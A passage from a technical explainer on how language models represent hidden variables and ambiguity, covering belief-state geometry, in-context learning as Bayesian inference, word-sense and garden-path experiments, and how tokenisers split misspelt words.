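One of their HMMs repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a random digit. Its hidden states are "0 is next", "1 is next" and "R is next", each with a probability of 1/3 at the start. If the observer first sees a 1, it came from either the fixed 1 or R, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. R is therefore next with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. If a 0 follows, "0 is next" and "1 is next" each have a probability of 1/2.

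An observer who sees 0 and then 1 instead knows that R is next. The next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether the observer saw 0, 1 or 1, 0, but the belief states differ. The token after that must be 0 if the observer saw 0, 1, but is 1 with probability 3/4 if the observer saw 1, 0. A predictor that ignored this difference would predict that later token less accurately.

With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty about one state and the centre for equal probabilities. For an HMM called Mess3, the correct belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, which represents each token with 64 numbers, on Mess3's output. They then fitted a probe, a simple model that reads a property off a network's representations, here by taking weighted sums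 of the 64 numbers. The probe recovered the fractal from the last layer, including for inputs they had not used to fit it. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the probe placed every point near the centre, so it does not produce the fractal from just any data.

In Mess3, however, the belief state can be worked out from the next-token probabilities, so the probe might have found only the network's predictions. The researchers therefore also used a second HMM, in which many of the 36 belief states imply the same next-token probabilities. It emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token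 probabilities much less closely (0.31). This time, the researchers could read off the belief states only by combining all the layers.

Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network updates its belief states by Bayes' rule. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot apply the update once for every token of a long text. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2024), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that the intermediate representations form fractals closely related to, but distinct from, the correct belief states. They traced these fractals to a constrained form of updating. The linear encoding is also not necessary for good prediction, since a hand-built transformer perfectly solves the task with the random digits without encoding the belief states this way.

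The HMMs in these experiments had at most five hidden states and three different tokens. A full belief state for English would need far more numbers than a model's vectors have, so a real model could only represent it in compressed form.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

The hidden variable can also be the task someone wants done. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The prompt contains no instruction to name nationalities, and the model's weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning.

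Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that it follows from learning to predict coherent documents. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts the later sentences of a document better if it infers from the earlier ones what kind of document it is. Xie and colleagues call this hidden variable the concept. When a prompt contains examples, the model can infer the concept they share, and its prediction is again a weighted sum:

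P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt).

The formula uses an integral because there can be a continuous range of concepts. The weight of the right concept can grow quickly. If each example is twice as likely under that concept as under a rival, ten examples favour it by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1.

However, a list of examples is unlikely text. In real biographies, for example, "Mahatma Gandhi" rarely follows "German". Xie and colleagues proved that the most likely answer still becomes the correct one as the number of examples grows, provided that each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure. Longer examples make this condition easier to meet. The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly and that the concept occurs in that text.

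To test the account, the researchers generated about ten million tokens of artificial text from five concepts, each an HMM with its own transition probabilities. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, on this text and gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When all the training text came from one concept, more examples made no difference. In-context learning also failed when the training text contained random transitions between tokens. The networks therefore needed documents with a consistent hidden concept, not just varied sequences.

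Other results fit an ideal observer less well. Changing the order of the same four examples could change a transformer's accuracy by 10–40%, though order is irrelevant to an observer who treats the examples as independent. In one comparison, an LSTM predicted held-out text slightly less well than the largest transformer but answered 96% of the prompts correctly, compared with the transformer's 85%, so how well a network predicts ordinary text does not fully determine how it will interpret an unusual prompt. The transformer also failed on prompts from five concepts that were absent from its training text.

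### The diversity of training tasks

That last failure raises the question of whether in-context learning can only select among tasks a model already knows. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*, call this selection "skill recognition" and distinguish it from "skill learning", in which a model learns a new task from the examples. They classify Xie and colleagues' account as skill recognition and object that the evidence for such accounts was either synthetic or purely theoretical.

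*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) reports an experiment in which the number of training tasks determined whether a transformer could solve new ones. Each task was a linear function, and the transformer had to predict its value for a new input from several examples. The researchers varied the number of different functions but kept the total number of training sequences the same. With up to about 64 functions, the transformer's error was close to that of an ideal Bayesian observer who considers only those functions possible. It performed nearly optimally on those functions but could not solve new ones.

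When trained on many more functions, the transformer stopped matching the Bayesian observer whose prior covers only the training functions, and it began to solve new tasks. For small transformers the threshold was about 2¹¹·⁵, or roughly 2,900 functions, and above it they learned much as they would have with an unlimited supply. According to Mao and colleagues, the network then acts like least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data. The 2023 study calls this non-Bayesian, but that is true only relative to a prior limited to the training tasks. Bayes' rule also leads to least squares when the prior favours no linear function over any other. The transformer behaved as if its prior covered a whole family of tasks, though it had seen only some of them, and this broader prior let it generalise.

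Linear functions are much simpler than the tasks people give chatbots, so the threshold doesn't show how many tasks a language model needs. Later theory has kept the Bayesian framework. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) argues that the limits on performance depend on Bayesian uncertainty about the task in the prompt as well as on pretraining. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the account to large language models and to steering, in which researchers change a model's output by adding a vector to its representations.

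### Belief states in larger models and more natural text

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ordinary language models form belief states about processes they first encounter in a prompt. The researchers gave six open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, strings of letters like "F Q V F Q", each 20,000 letters long, generated by 40 hidden Markov models (HMMs), 30 of them newly designed. A language model has to work out both how the process behaves and which hidden state the process is in. The language models' predictions improved rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

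Qwen's final predictions were typically about as good as those of a program that uses only the last three to five letters, so a simple mechanism could have achieved this accuracy without belief states. But linear probes recovered the belief states from the models' representations with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the HMM and the model. In two of the families, the representations contained information about the belief state that the next-letter probabilities could not explain.

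The researchers also replaced or shifted the part of the representation that encoded the belief state at the last ten positions, so that it encoded a different belief state. The model's prediction moved towards the one that the new belief state implied, mainly when they intervened in the last third of the layers. Inserting random belief states did not have this effect. This is better evidence than a successful probe because it shows that the model uses what the probe found.

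Some doubts remain. The next-letter probabilities are only one component of a belief state, but they may account for the changed predictions. The researchers could not establish whether the rest affects later predictions. They also selected HMMs with low entropy and interesting belief states. Probes recovered a surprising amount even when the input was random letters.

Sequences of letters are still far from ordinary prose. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, came closer by adding an artificial hidden variable to text from a language model. While Google's Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea added one of eight feature directions to the model's representations at each token, which slightly changed its choice of words. The directions were arranged in a ring, and each stayed active for about 20 tokens on average before one of its two neighbours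 replaced it. A smaller transformer then learned to predict the resulting text without any information about the directions.

A probe on this transformer explained about half of the variation in the correct posterior (R² = 0.49) and identified the active direction for 57.7% of the tokens. Guessing would achieve 12.5%, and an ideal observer who knew the exact effect of each direction would achieve 76.2%. Jerpelea also trained a second transformer on text in which the variable jumped to any of the other seven directions with equal probability. This transformer reached an R² of 0.41 on the documents with the ring. The two networks were equally good up to the first change of direction in a document, and after that the network that had learned the ring did better. This is what we would expect if the first network combined the evidence of each word with a prior about which direction was likely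 to come next.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the larger Gemma-2-9B for belief states on ordinary web text, where nobody knows the correct hidden variables. The possible probabilities of three alternatives form a triangle, so Levinson looked for groups of features whose combined activity has that shape or a similar one with more corners. Two tests checked whether position within the shape predicted the next token significantly better than any single feature did. Five of 13 candidate groups passed at least one test, while none of three comparison groups of randomly chosen features passed.

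One of the five groups seemed to encode whether a text is in the first, second or third person. It was the only group for which steering also moved the model's text towards the intended alternative. It scored 0.419, but one random group reached 0.358. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary. The evidence for belief states is therefore good for artificial sequences but much weaker for the hidden variables of natural language, such as the sense of a word or the structure of a sentence.

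### The curse of ambiguity

Even if the weighted sum is the ideal prediction, it may be hard for a model to learn. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) argue in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that the more next tokens are plausible, the less accurately a model learns their probabilities. They call any such spread over next tokens "ambiguity", which is a broader use of the word than in linguistics. For example, "The cat sat on the" has one reading, but "mat", "floor" and "couch" can all follow. Conversely, a sentence with two readings may have an almost certain next token if both readings lead to the same word.

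Linguistic ambiguity increases the spread of likely next words when the readings predict different words. Suppose each sense of "bank" has ten equally likely continuations and the two senses share none. Zucchet and colleagues measure the effective number of continuations as e raised to the power of the entropy. With the priors of 0.8 and 0.2, this number is about 16.5. It falls to 13.0 after "fishing", and would be 10 if the context settled the sense completely.

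Their mathematical results concern the last step of a language model, which converts a vector of h numbers into probabilities for the d tokens in the vocabulary. They call h the embedding dimension. In the simplified case they analyse, k tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible.

The number of contexts whose distributions this step can store is roughly proportional to hd/k, where hd is the number of weights available. Storing a context means raising the scores of k tokens instead of one, and these changes interfere with the scores stored for other contexts. If the weights could store a million contexts with one continuation each, they could store only about 50,000 contexts with 20 continuations each.

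The vector also needs enough entries to single out any possible set of k tokens. It can represent all such distributions exactly once h reaches 2k, so 20 continuations require at least 40 entries. Qwen3.5-9B has 4,096, well above this minimum, but the minimum assumes that the earlier layers produce ideal vectors. When the vectors contain small errors, the known constructions need more entries, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of d/k.

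Learning is slower too. At the start of training, the KL divergence falls at a rate proportional to 1/k, so progress on a context with 20 continuations is 20 times slower than on one with a single continuation. Training text also shows only one continuation at a time. If 20 tokens are equally likely, each should get a probability of 0.05, but every example raises the score of the token that happened to occur relative to the other 19. The scores therefore keep fluctuating around their correct values. In the simplified model, this sampling noise adds a floor to the KL divergence of

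(k − 1)/4k.

For k = 1 the floor is 0, because the same token always follows. For k = 20 it is 19/80 = 0.2375, and it approaches 0.25 as k grows. A divergence of 0.2375 means that, on geometric average, the model assigns about 79% of the correct probability to the tokens that occur. The calculation assumes that the adjustments stay the same size throughout training. Developers usually make them smaller towards the end, which should lower the floor in practice.

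Zucchet and colleagues first tested the theory by training a transformer with four million weights on text in which each word depended only on the two before it, so they knew the true probabilities. Among contexts that occurred equally often, the model's predictions were worse where more words were plausible, and it gave too much probability to words that could not occur. As the theory predicts, longer vectors improved predictions mainly in contexts with many plausible next words. Training on the full set of probabilities instead of single sampled words also helped mainly in those contexts. Longer training and a larger network improved predictions in all contexts about equally.

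Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text, so the researchers used the predictions of OLMo-2 13B, an open model with 13 billion weights, as a stand-in. They then measured how much the predictions of the smaller OLMo-2 1B differed from the larger model's. Among contexts of similar estimated frequency, the difference was again larger where more tokens were plausible. This evidence is indirect because the larger model's predictions are themselves far from the true distribution and the frequency estimates are coarse.

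The two models' predictions were also close in some rare contexts, where the models could copy the continuation from earlier in the text. The theory leaves out such general mechanisms because it treats every context as a separate item to store. Zucchet and colleagues acknowledge that a real model can accurately predict the continuation of a rare context by using structure that the context shares with others, for example when the possible continuations are synonyms. They expect the curse to be weaker in larger models but not to disappear entirely.

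## How a transformer settles on one reading of a word or sentence

The embedding of "bank" lies between its financial and riverside senses. In "After a morning of fishing we sat on the bank", the later layers have to move this vector towards the riverside sense, using information that attention brings in from the other words.

### Attention applied to "bank"

The two-dimensional vectors from the earlier example can illustrate the calculation: money = (1, 0), river = (0, 1) and bank = (0.8, 0.6). For simplicity, suppose that only "fishing" and "bank" itself matter, and that the query of "bank" has a dot product of 2.0 with the key of "fishing" and of 1.15 with its own key. The layer exponentiates these two scores and divides each result by their sum:

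weight of "fishing" = exp(2.0) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.15)) = 7.39 / 10.55 = 0.7

weight of "bank" = exp(1.15) / (exp(2.0) + exp(1.15)) = 3.16 / 10.55 = 0.3

The layer then adds up the words' value vectors in these proportions. Suppose the value vector of "fishing" equals the river vector and the value vector of "bank" equals its embedding. The result is

0.7 × (0, 1) + 0.3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.24, 0.88).

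The new vector's cosine similarity with money falls from 0.8 to about 0.26, and its similarity with river rises from 0.6 to about 0.96. If the sentence contained "loan" instead, and the value vector of "loan" equalled the money vector, the same weights would give (0.94, 0.18), which has a similarity of 0.98 with money and 0.19 with river. These similarities measure only the vector's direction, not the posterior probabilities of the two readings. The model's prediction also depends on what the remaining layers do with the vector.

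The example replaces the word's existing vector with the weighted sum, but a real layer adds the two together. Here that would give (1.04, 1.48), with more moderate similarities of 0.57 and 0.82, so it may take several layers to move a word clearly towards one sense. Each layer also has many attention heads, which are separate sets of queries, keys and values that work in parallel, followed by an MLP. Most importantly, the example assumes that "fishing" gets a weight of 0.7 and contributes the river vector, whereas a real model has to learn both during training.

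Word order matters too. In "We sat on the bank and spent the morning fishing", a model that reads from left to right has computed all its representations of "bank" before it reaches "fishing", so it can combine the two words only at "fishing" or a later word.

### ELMo and BERT

Researchers were using context-dependent vectors several years before chatbots became popular. The Allen Institute for AI published ELMo in early 2018. It used LSTMs, the older type of network, to read each sentence once in each direction, and combined the results into a vector for every word. Later that year Google published BERT, a transformer that learned to fill in words hidden from a text. Its attention runs in both directions, so "fishing" can change the vector of "bank" even when it comes later in the sentence. Most chatbots run on models that can't do this, because their attention doesn't reach later words.

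In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh compared ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 and found that a word's vectors in different sentences were less similar in the higher layers. This might suggest that a model separates the senses of an ambiguous word more with each layer, up to the last.

### Word senses from layer to layer

Later measurements on ambiguous words show a less regular progression. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared a word's representations in two sentences at every layer of three models. The words included homonyms such as "bank", whose senses are unrelated, and polysemes that have acquired a new but related sense, such as "mouse" (the animal and the computer device). Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the sentences and the researchers edited them.

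The study included a pair of sentences only if the model's next-token predictions for the two clearly differed. This left 156 to 167 homonyms and 86 to 94 polysemes per model. The results therefore show what happens when a model distinguishes two sentences, but not how often models succeed in doing so.

The researchers measured the distance between two representations as 1 minus their cosine similarity. The typical distances for homonyms were as follows (means for GPT-2, medians for the other models).

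| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 12 layers | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 28 layers | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 64 layers | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In all three models, the distance was greatest in the middle layers and then fell, although it rose again in Qwen's last layer. Polysemes showed the same pattern.

The researchers used the "logit lens", which applies the model's final step directly to the intermediate vectors, to see what each layer's representation implied for the next token. The KL divergence between the predictions for the two sentences kept growing through the network. In GPT-2 it averaged 2.08 in the early layers, 10.70 in the middle layers and 16.45 in the late layers, even though the vectors had become more similar again in the late layers.

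Two vectors can have a high cosine similarity and still lead to opposite predictions. Suppose the representation of "bank" is (10, 1) in a sentence about a river and (10, −1) in a sentence about money. Their cosine similarity is 99/101 ≈ 0.98, because the large first entry dominates. But if the output vectors of "muddy" and "closed" are (0, 2) and (0, −2), only the second entry affects the choice between these words. In the river sentence, "muddy" scores 2 and "closed" scores −2, which makes "muddy" e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely as "closed". In the money sentence the scores are reversed, so "closed" is 55 times as likely as "muddy".

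Many pairs differ in part of speech as well as sense, such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon in the stream" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". A noun and a verb need different continuations whatever they mean, so not all of the measured differences concern word senses. In other pairs, the words that settle the meaning come after the ambiguous word. All three models process text from left to right, so they must represent "pen" identically in "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs".

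As a control, Scott and colleagues measured the same distances in Llama for words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distance in the middle layers was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for homonyms. Changes in position and grammatical role are therefore not enough to explain the distance between homonyms. The control words mostly remained nouns, though, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of part of speech.

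### Swapping representations between sentences

Vectors can differ without affecting the model's output, so the researchers used activation patching to test whether these differences did. Activation patching replaces an internal state with one from another run of the model. This required pairs of sentences in which the ambiguous word has the same position, such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". The researchers copied the vector of "bank" at one layer from one sentence and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed the other. They counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the vector came from.

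For homonyms, 23–34% of the tokens matched after a swap in the early layers, 66–79% in the middle layers and 95–97% in the late layers. The early swaps may have had no effect, because the selection rules allowed the two sentences to share almost 40% of their likely tokens before any swap.

The figure for late layers is also less informative than it looks, because Scott and colleagues do not specify at which word they compared the predictions. If they compared them at "bank" itself, a swap near the end of the network would transfer the prediction almost automatically, since few layers remain to change it.

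Swaps in the middle layers provide the best evidence, because the remaining layers could still use "local" to move "bank" back towards the financial sense. The prediction mostly followed the inserted vector anyway, so by the middle of the network, the word's own representation seems to contain most of what the earlier context contributed.

The three models depended on different layers. Setting the activations of a single early layer to zero removed both the separation between the vectors and the difference between the predictions in GPT-2 and Qwen. In Llama, the vectors stayed well separated after this kind of intervention, but the predictions became almost the same. This suggests that transformers do not all resolve ambiguity at the same stage.

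Search engines and similar software often compare the meanings of two texts by the cosine similarity of vectors from a model's last layers. Scott and colleagues warn that this can understate how clearly the model distinguishes two senses. They suggest taking vectors from the middle layers or also using the model's predictions. However, they did not test a search system, and such systems usually combine the vectors of a whole text, often with a model trained to compare texts. They also did not correct their cosine similarities for the tendency of unrelated words' vectors to point in similar directions, which differs between layers. Their result is a good reason to test which layer works best, but it doesn't show how much accuracy current search systems lose.

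### Garden-path sentences

A word's sense may be clear from the words before it, but the structure of a sentence can mislead a reader until a later word arrives. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", most people first take "the deer" to be what the man hunted. But "ran" needs a subject, and that subject has to be "the deer". Linguists call this a garden-path sentence. People slow down at the word that rules out their first reading. Such sentences are useful for research on models because researchers know exactly which word that is.

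Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for both readings of such sentences inside Pythia-70m, a model with only 70 million weights. One of their examples begins "After the politician signed the bill". A comma next would mean that the politician signed the bill, while "was" would make "the bill" the subject of a new clause and leave what the politician signed unstated. The model gave the comma a higher probability than "was", as one would expect from human readers. For fragments like "The guitarist knew the song", it gave "was" a higher probability than a full stop.

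To find out which features caused these preferences, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the difference between the two probabilities. They kept the 65 most influential features for the "politician" sentences and 155 for the "guitarist" sentences, then worked out by hand what each one responded to. Most responded to a single word, such as "the". In the upper layers, some responded to objects, some to subjects and some to places where a subordinate clause could end.

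For the "politician" sentences, the researchers switched off the object features at "bill" and switched on the subject features. They also changed the features that mark the end of the clause, moving it to "signed". The model then preferred "was". Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect. The grammatical features therefore influence which reading the model favours.

Features for both readings were active on the ambiguous fragments. Their average activity was between 0.27 and 0.41, and more than half of the features for each reading were active. A probe for grammatical relations also gave both readings some probability in every layer, although its results in the last layer were poor. Pythia-70m thus seems to keep the less likely structure available while favouring the other. Hanna and Mueller point out that representing two readings is different from recognising that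 a sentence is ambiguous, which a model would need to do to understand a pun or ask what somebody meant.

The selected features only partly explain the model's behaviour. The researchers measured their faithfulness, the proportion of the model's preference that remains when they remove all other features. A perfect score is 1. For the "guitarist" sentences, the selected features reproduced only about a fifth of the preference (0.20). For the "politician" sentences, they produced a preference more than three times as strong as the full model's (3.48), so other features must normally counteract them. Getting close to 1 would take many hundreds of features.

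In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) raise a more general doubt about sparse autoencoders. They show that these networks treat the features at one token as independent of those at earlier tokens, although in the models they measured, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's representation. They propose a method that separates what the context predicts from what is new at each token, and report that it parses garden-path sentences correctly, while existing sparse autoencoders do badly on them. These findings make any list of features less certain, but they don't invalidate Hanna and Mueller's interventions, which changed the model's predictions.

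### Answering questions about a sentence

A model may favour one structure while it reads a sentence and still give an answer that fits another. Hanna and Mueller tested this with yes-or-no questions. In "The boy fed the chicken smiled", somebody gave the boy chicken to eat, so the answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" should be no. Pythia-70m often gave the same answer to every question, so they used Google's larger Gemma-2-2b, in which they had also found subject and object features that influence how the model continues a sentence.

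Gemma correctly answered 83.3% of the questions about "guitarist" sentences and 70.9% of those about "politician" sentences, where guessing would give 50%. But the features that influenced its answers almost never overlapped with those that influenced its predictions during reading (0% for "guitarist" sentences and 0.2% for "politician" sentences). Changing the features behind its predictions hardly affected the answers. Many of the features that did influence the answers promoted "yes" or "no" in general, for example by responding to phrases such as "Of course".

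People who misread a garden-path sentence are thought to go back and work out its structure again. The researchers found no sign that Gemma does this when it answers a question about such a sentence. It neither reused its earlier grammatical features nor produced new ones that noticeably affected its answer. The researchers cannot rule out such features, since their method finds only the most influential ones. Still, as with Winograd schemas, a correct answer is little evidence of how the model reached it.

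### Whether models keep more structures open than people

Language models are much less surprised by garden-path sentences than people are. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, discuss an experiment in which 2,000 people read such sentences one word at a time. One was "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", in which somebody served the girl lamb. For sentences of this type, people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read the disambiguating verb and the next two words than when the sentence began "The girl who was fed the lamb".

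GPT-2's surprisal for these words was about 4 bits higher in the ambiguous version. In ordinary sentences, each extra bit of surprisal adds about 2 milliseconds to people's reading time. Surprisal therefore predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds, but the actual delay was nearly 40 times as long.

A possible explanation is that people can keep only a few structures in mind. A reader who has settled on the girl feeding the lamb can't fit "remained" into the sentence, whereas a model that still gives some weight to the other structure can. Nobody can directly set how many structures GPT-2 considers, so Timkey and colleagues used recurrent neural network grammars, which predict a sentence's structure together with its words. The researchers trained 20 of them and varied how many of the most probable structures a model kept after each word, from 1 to 1,000. The prediction for the next word was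 the weighted sum over readings, limited to the structures the model had kept.

Keeping fewer structures increased the predicted delay, which was longest with roughly two to ten. But it was shortest with only one, because that structure was usually so poor that the verb was unexpected in the unambiguous sentence too. Even the longest predicted delays were far shorter than people's. The researchers then removed every structure that fitted the correct reading, leaving only those that fitted the wrong one. The predicted delay was still much too short, because even with the wrong structure, the models gave a fairly high probability to a verb that this structure does not allow.

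The number of structures therefore can't explain the difference. Timkey and colleagues think it more likely that people need the extra time to reanalyse the sentence, a step with no counterpart in next-word probabilities. Recurrent neural network grammars work differently from transformers, so the experiment doesn't show how many structures a transformer keeps. The difference may also depend on training. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) cites work by Yoshida and colleagues from the same year in which suitably trained language models did account for the human delay.

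### What remains of an abandoned reading

Ding's own experiments concern the text that follows a garden-path sentence. In 2006, a group led by Roger van Gompel asked people to complete fragments such as "While the nurse washed". Their completions included an object 33.6% of the time when they had just read a garden-path sentence and 29.1% when they had read the same sentence with a comma that prevented the misreading, so the reading they had given up still influenced what they said next.

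A transformer could show the same effect because it cannot rewrite its representations of earlier tokens. It computes its representations of "the deer" from only "While the man hunted the deer", so they are identical to those in "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", where the man does hunt the deer. Later tokens draw on these representations through attention, but only the representations at "ran" and after it can reflect the correct structure. The architecture alone does not determine whether later tokens draw more on the old representations or the new ones.

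Ding studied this in 24 open models, the largest of which had 70 billion weights. After a garden-path sentence, each model received the beginning of an unrelated one, such as "While the nurse washed the baby". A comma after "baby" makes the baby the object of "washed", and a comma after "washed" makes it the subject of a new clause. The measure L is the logarithm of how much more probable the first version is than the second:

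L = log P(While the nurse washed the baby,) − log P(While the nurse washed, the baby).

A garden-path sentence could raise L for reasons unrelated to its abandoned reading, such as missing a comma that most writers would include or containing a verb that often takes an object. Ding therefore compared four versions of each sentence.

| Verb | Without a comma | With a comma |
|---|---|---|
| "hunted" | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. |
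| "slept" | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. |

Nobody can sleep a deer, so only the sentence with "hunted" and no comma leads the model to an object reading that it then has to give up. The remaining effect of that reading, which Ding calls the residue, is

residue = (L after "hunted" − L after "slept", both without a comma) − (L after "hunted" − L after "slept", both with a comma).

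If the missing comma or the choice of verb raises L by itself, the increase occurs in two of the four sentences and cancels out.

The residue was positive in all 22 models in the main experiment and averaged 0.72. Since L is a natural logarithm, a residue of this size roughly doubles the odds of the object reading. It was 76% as large as the effect Ding found when he replaced the garden-path sentence with the version in which the man really does hunt the deer. The residue was also positive in all 22 models on a second set of sentences and in all 24 models on a third. When 12 models continued the fragments freely, their sentences contained an object about 5 percentage points more often than predicted from the controls.

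Another control tested whether the model had learned from the first sentence that its writer leaves out commas. "While the man hunted they ran into the woods" also lacks a comma, but "they" cannot be an object. The garden-path sentence raised L by 0.47 more than this version did, so about two thirds of the residue depends on a noun phrase that could be an object.

The words "hunted the deer" might also have an effect simply because they are adjacent. They are also adjacent in "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", where the grammar rules out "the deer" as the object of "hunted". This sentence's residue was typically only 12% as large, but it reached 45% in Llama-3.1-70B. So in some of the stronger models, part of the effect seems to come from adjacent words that merely look like a verb and its object.

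Ding used activation patching in nine models to locate the residue. Replacing the representations of "the deer" with those from the version with a comma left 37% of the residue on average. In the two largest models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it left about 1%, though these estimates are uncertain by about 20 percentage points or more. Replacing the representations of "ran into the woods" did not reduce the residue on average. The abandoned reading therefore affects later text mainly through the representations of words that the model processed before it reached "ran". In two of three models tested, replacing representations only in the upper half of the network had no effect, so the relevant information is in the lower and middle layers.

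The garden-path sentence also has an opposing effect, as it makes the models more likely to predict or produce another sentence of the same kind, such as "While the nurse washed the baby cried". This adaptation is stronger when "ran" was more surprising, and it depends on the representations from "ran" onwards. After a garden-path sentence, up to 29% of a model's continuations were garden-path sentences without a comma. Repeating the human experiment without controlling for this gives a misleading result. In Llama-3.1-70B, objects were 17.6 percentage points less common after a garden-path sentence than after the version with a comma. When Ding excluded the garden-path continuations, objects were more common after the garden-path sentence in all 12 models.

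The residue is separate from the models' wrong answers to questions. The models often answered yes to "Did the man hunt the deer?", but sentences that led to more such answers did not leave a larger residue. This fits Hanna and Mueller's finding that answering questions depends on different features than reading does. The evidence for the residue is strong for English sentences of this type in open models. Ding chose the four-sentence comparison after looking at results from two models, but the result held on sentences set aside in advance. Closed models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude have not been tested.

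### Resolving, holding and revising a reading

These experiments suggest that a transformer can resolve an ambiguity without discarding the other reading. When the clue comes before the word, the representation of "bank" moves towards one sense and the prediction changes to match. When the clue has not yet appeared, Pythia-70m keeps features for both structures active. We would expect this from a network that weighs readings by their probability. But the experiments did not test whether the strength of those features matches the probability of each reading, so the network could be keeping both readings but giving them the wrong weights.

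Revising a reading is harder for these models because they can only add new representations to the old ones. This also applies to plain statements of fact. Ding gave nine models texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and measured how they continued "To confirm, the meeting is on". In eight models, the corrected statement raised the odds of "Thursday" relative to "Monday" by a factor of about 2 to 10, compared with a text in which Thursday was the day of a dinner, not the meeting. In the ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it lowered those odds. These results don't show how often a model would answer "Thursday".

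In six of the nine models, the old value influenced the answer through the words after it, including the correction itself. In the other three, including Llama-3.1-70B, the answer drew directly on the original statement. Either way, the mistake stays in the input when the correction comes in a later message. Someone who notices an error in a request to a chatbot can remove it from the context by editing the original message and sending it again.

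## How models read misspelt and broken text

In the examples so far, the words were spelt correctly and the model had to work out their meaning. A typing error creates a problem earlier, because it changes the tokens the model receives. Models still often read the word as the writer intended, and experiments on their inner workings partly explain how.

### How one wrong letter changes the tokens

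A tokeniser is a program that splits text into tokens. Developers build its vocabulary from a large sample of text, usually by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol, until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words remain split into several.

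The tokeniser splits a new text by applying its merges in the order it learned them. Suppose its merges include the five in this table.

| Merge | Result for "doctor" | Result for "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o |
| o + r | d, o, c, t, or | d, o, c, t, r, o |
| d + o | do, c, t, or | do, c, t, r, o |
| c + t | do, ct, or | do, ct, r, o |
| ct + or | do, ctor | do, ct, r, o |
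| do + ctor | doctor | do, ct, r, o |

Misspelling "doctor" as "doctro" replaces one familiar token with four fragments. Real tokenisers have tens of thousands of merges and may split "doctro" differently, but the problem is the same. The embedding of "doctor" encodes much of what the model has learned about doctors, but the model doesn't use it for the misspelt word. The model also has no direct way to detect that the two words contain the same letters, because it receives "doctor" as one vector rather than six letters.

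A misplaced space can also make a tokeniser split words in the wrong places. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("number of days"), which the Llama 3.2 tokeniser splits into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı" after a spacing error. But a very common misspelling such as "teh" may get its own token if the tokeniser was trained on unedited web pages.

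### Assembling a word from its pieces

Detokenisation assembles the pieces of a word into one representation of the whole word. This happens at the last piece, the only one that can draw on all the others. Attention in the early layers first carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the MLP then combines this signal with the last piece's representation.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) established this with activation patching, mostly in Llama 2-7B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2023. They split words that are normally single tokens into two pieces, such as "po|or" for "poor", and compared the model's representation of the last piece with that of the intact word. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two representations near the end of the network.

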